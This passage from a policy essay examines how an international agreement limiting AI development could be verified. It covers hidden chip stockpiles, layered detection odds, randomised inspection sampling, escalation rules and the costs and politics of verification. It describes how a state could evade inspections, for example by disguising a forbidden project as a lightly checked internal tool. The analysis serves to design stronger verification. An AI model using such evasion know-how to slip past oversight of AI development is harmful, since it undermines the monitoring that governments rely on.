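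The threshold of 10,000 chips comes from one study of satellite images, in which software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state that tries to hide its chips might be able to conceal 10,000, or even 100,000.

Many AI chips could be hidden. Of the 20.2 million leading AI chips produced, researchers have traced 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

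This is a serious problem for the strictest proposals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also at MIRI, have drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances in AI. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the agreement would require monitoring groups of chips equivalent to as few as 16 H100s, about a 600th of the smallest size that satellites can reliably find. Inspectors would depend on sales records and informants to find the smaller groups.

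Baker and colleagues set a much higher threshold, but better chips and algorithms will let states do dangerous work with less hardware. They accept that verification can't stop this indefinitely, but it can give governments time to prepare defences before a new capability spreads.

### What several layers add up to

Suppose three layers would detect a particular violation with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. These numbers, and those in the sampling example below, are invented. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all three miss the violation is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the chance that at least one detects it is 0.79.

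If there is a 20% chance that one cause disables all three layers, which otherwise work as before, detection falls to 0.8 × 0.79, or about 63%. Adding a fourth layer with a detection probability of 0.5 would raise this to 72%, if the same cause could disable it too. Halving the chance of the shared cause instead would raise it to 71%. Unless the verifier addresses the shared cause, adding more such layers can never raise detection above 80%.

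Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", but it is easy to think of causes that would disable several:

- The verifier may rely on a single declared inventory of chips. Job records, taps and sensors will all miss a warehouse that isn't on the list.
- The same trusted computers may analyse the data from taps and sensors, so one software flaw could hide a violation from both.
- A state may give secret work to a small group whom it has vetted and keeps under surveillance. This could defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and human spies.
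- AI agents may replace most of the engineers, leaving fewer people who could talk.

The verifier can rely less on the declared inventory by compiling a second one from chipmakers' production records. Baker and colleagues also suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction.

Layers can also strengthen one another, which would make the 79% too low. A state that wants to defeat the security features in its chips needs specialists, and each one it recruits might blow the whistle. Such specialists are also scarce. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has perhaps 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students.

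### How to spend 40 checks

A verifier with limited resources must also decide which activities to examine. Suppose a state declares 200 activities, one of which contains a violation, and the verifier can check only 40 of them but always finds a violation if the activity it checks contains one.

If the verifier picks 40 of the 200 activities at random, it has a 20% chance of finding the violation. Instead, it could divide the activities into strata and check the most important ones more heavily:

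| Stratum | Activities | Checks | Chance of finding a single violation there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Deployments | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Internal tools | 150 | 10 | 6.7% |

Stratifying the checks helps if honest errors are more common in the heavily checked strata. For example, if half of errors occur in large training runs, 30% in deployments and 20% in internal tools, the stratified plan finds 66% of them. It also helps if errors in training runs do more harm, which seems likely. It doesn't help if errors are equally likely in all 200 activities, because there are still only 40 checks and the average chance of finding an error is still 20%.

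A deceptive state, however, can choose where to put the violation. If it knows the plan, it will disguise its forbidden project as an internal tool and face a 6.7% chance of detection, a third of what it would face under uniform sampling. If it can use any stratum equally well, no plan can guarantee the verifier more than a 20% chance of detection, because adding checks in one stratum means removing them from another.

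The verifier could make its plan less predictable by tossing a coin before each round of inspections. On heads it would use the plan in the table, and on tails it would spend all 40 checks on internal tools. A state that knew about the coin but not the result would face a 16.7% chance of detection in each round if it hid a violation among the tools. Over six rounds, the chance of catching a continuing violation there would rise from 34% to 67%. But the number of checks would stay the same, so the chance of finding a violation in a given round would fall to 50% for training runs and 25% for deployments.

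If the odds were also secret, the state would have to guess which stratum had the weakest coverage, at least until it had watched the inspectors for a few years. Baker and colleagues favour publishing some details of verification methods so that experts can find weaknesses, while keeping others confidential. In this example, the verifier could publish a minimum number of checks for each stratum and allocate the rest secretly.

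The state should also have to hand over digital fingerprints of all 200 records before the verifier draws its sample. Otherwise it could alter the chosen records after the draw.

It would be even better not to let the state decide which stratum an activity belongs to. A job that occupies 10,000 chips for three months is not an ordinary internal tool, even if the state classifies it as one, and power meters could reveal such a job. If the state split the job among 20 of the 150 tools, a random check of 10 tools would have a 77% chance of including at least one piece, but the inspectors would still have to recognise it as part of something larger.

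### Rules for a combined verdict

Baker and colleagues focus on verification methods and say less about the institution that would run them. Someone would have to turn the results from all the layers into a verdict, and the agreement should settle in advance how.

The verifier should give a separate verdict on each of the four claims, because strong evidence on three can't make up for weak evidence on the other. It should also say what nobody tested. For example, if the 40 stratified checks found no violations, the verifier should report that result and add that it checked only 10 of the 150 internal tools and would probably have missed a single violation among them. If the state refused access without a good reason, that should count against it, as in a company audit.

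The agreement also needs to specify how much evidence justifies deeper inspection. Suppose each of the three layers in the earlier example has a 5% chance of a false alarm per round. If one alarm is enough, the verifier detects 79% of violations but wrongly suspects an honest state in 14% of rounds. If at least two layers must raise an alarm, false suspicions fall to under 1% of rounds, but detection falls to 35%. It would therefore make sense to let any layer start an inquiry but require confirmation from another layer before anyone imposes a penalty.

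Baker and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence:

1. Ask the state for an explanation.
2. Investigate the suspicious site or organisation more intensively, for example by taking larger samples.
3. Use more intrusive methods, such as letting inspectors read code that only software was allowed to examine before.
4. Demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation.
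5. Impose part of a penalty.

A tip from an intelligence agency could justify an investigation even if the agency wouldn't reveal its source. The tip alone shouldn't justify a penalty, because a rival state could have made it up.

When layers disagree, the verifier should first ask whether the layers that found nothing could have detected a violation, rather than simply take a vote. Suppose the sensors show 2.4 million unexplained chip-hours, while the taps and interviews reveal nothing unusual. If the taps covered only half the servers and no one interviewed the night shift, they could have missed a secret run, so their results are weak evidence of innocence.

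The verifier should then look for a test that distinguishes between the explanations. In this case, it could rerun part of the declared job on similar chips that it controls. If the state's code achieves only 35% utilisation, the gap has an innocent explanation, but if it achieves 50%, the state should be asked to explain the gap.

A permanent commission of experts from both sides could handle disputes about such tests. Baker and colleagues note that studies of arms control recommend this kind of commission. Punishment should be a separate decision. The IAEA, for example, reports apparent violations to states and the UN Security Council, which decide what to do.

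### Secrecy, cost, false alarms and consent

Inspectors who verify an agreement can also spy. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The number mattered because instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but neither side had based its number on science. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that AI worsens the conflict between verification and secrecy. More thorough checks expose more secrets, and better AI tools let inspectors infer more from what they see. If a state limits what inspectors see, domestic opponents of the agreement can use the remaining doubt to demand even more checks.

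Technology can reduce this problem. Baker and colleagues describe a "trusted cluster", where the verifier supplies and operates the computers while the inspected state controls the doors and everything that leaves the building. The state brings in its model, and perhaps only a "pass" or "fail" comes out. The Oxford report similarly proposes a data centre that both sides have verified. However, the verifier would need more than a one-word result to resolve an ambiguous case, so a serious investigation would probably still expose some secrets.

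Replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. States could reduce the cost of verification by starting with whistleblower programmes and interviews, which need little new technology, and by putting one sensor on each rack of servers instead of one on every chip, if they accepted a larger margin of error. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests testing verification methods on American export controls first. The United States would benefit from checking where its chips go and what buyers do with them even if no international agreement followed.

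Adding layers would make false alarms more common. Going from three layers to six would raise the chance of wrongly suspecting an honest state in any round from 14% to 26%. The state should be able to explain most of these alarms. The verifier could also help developers run their code more efficiently, so that fewer honest training runs looked suspicious. But a government looking for an excuse to abandon the agreement could exploit any alarm, and better sensors wouldn't prevent that.

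The hardest objection to answer is that the states may never agree. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, said of China in September 2026 that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He is partly right for now, since the hardware layers aren't ready. But satellites and intelligence agencies can already look for the largest data centres, and governments could pay for research on the remaining layers.

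War on the Rocks acknowledges that a state has little reason to accept even monitoring if it expects a lead in AI to be decisive. Verification can't solve this problem, but fear might make such a state more willing to cooperate. Baker and colleagues point out that the Cuban Missile Crisis pushed the United States and the Soviet Union towards cooperation.

States may also fear the verifier, because whoever issues the licences for licence-dependent chips could switch off a rival's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. Alternatively, each state could issue its own licences while the verifier watched, so the verifier would know about every chip in use but couldn't disable any.

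More modest agreements are easier to imagine. War on the Rocks considers one in which the United States and China would only have to declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. In September 2026, the United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Such an arrangement would require even less verification, but each state could presumably choose not to report its most embarrassing incidents.

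The two countries could also work together on verification methods before agreeing on any limits. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to carry out research that both sides would trust. Joint work would be useful because neither government is likely to let the other install a device in its data centres unless it has helped design the device or at least taken a few units apart.
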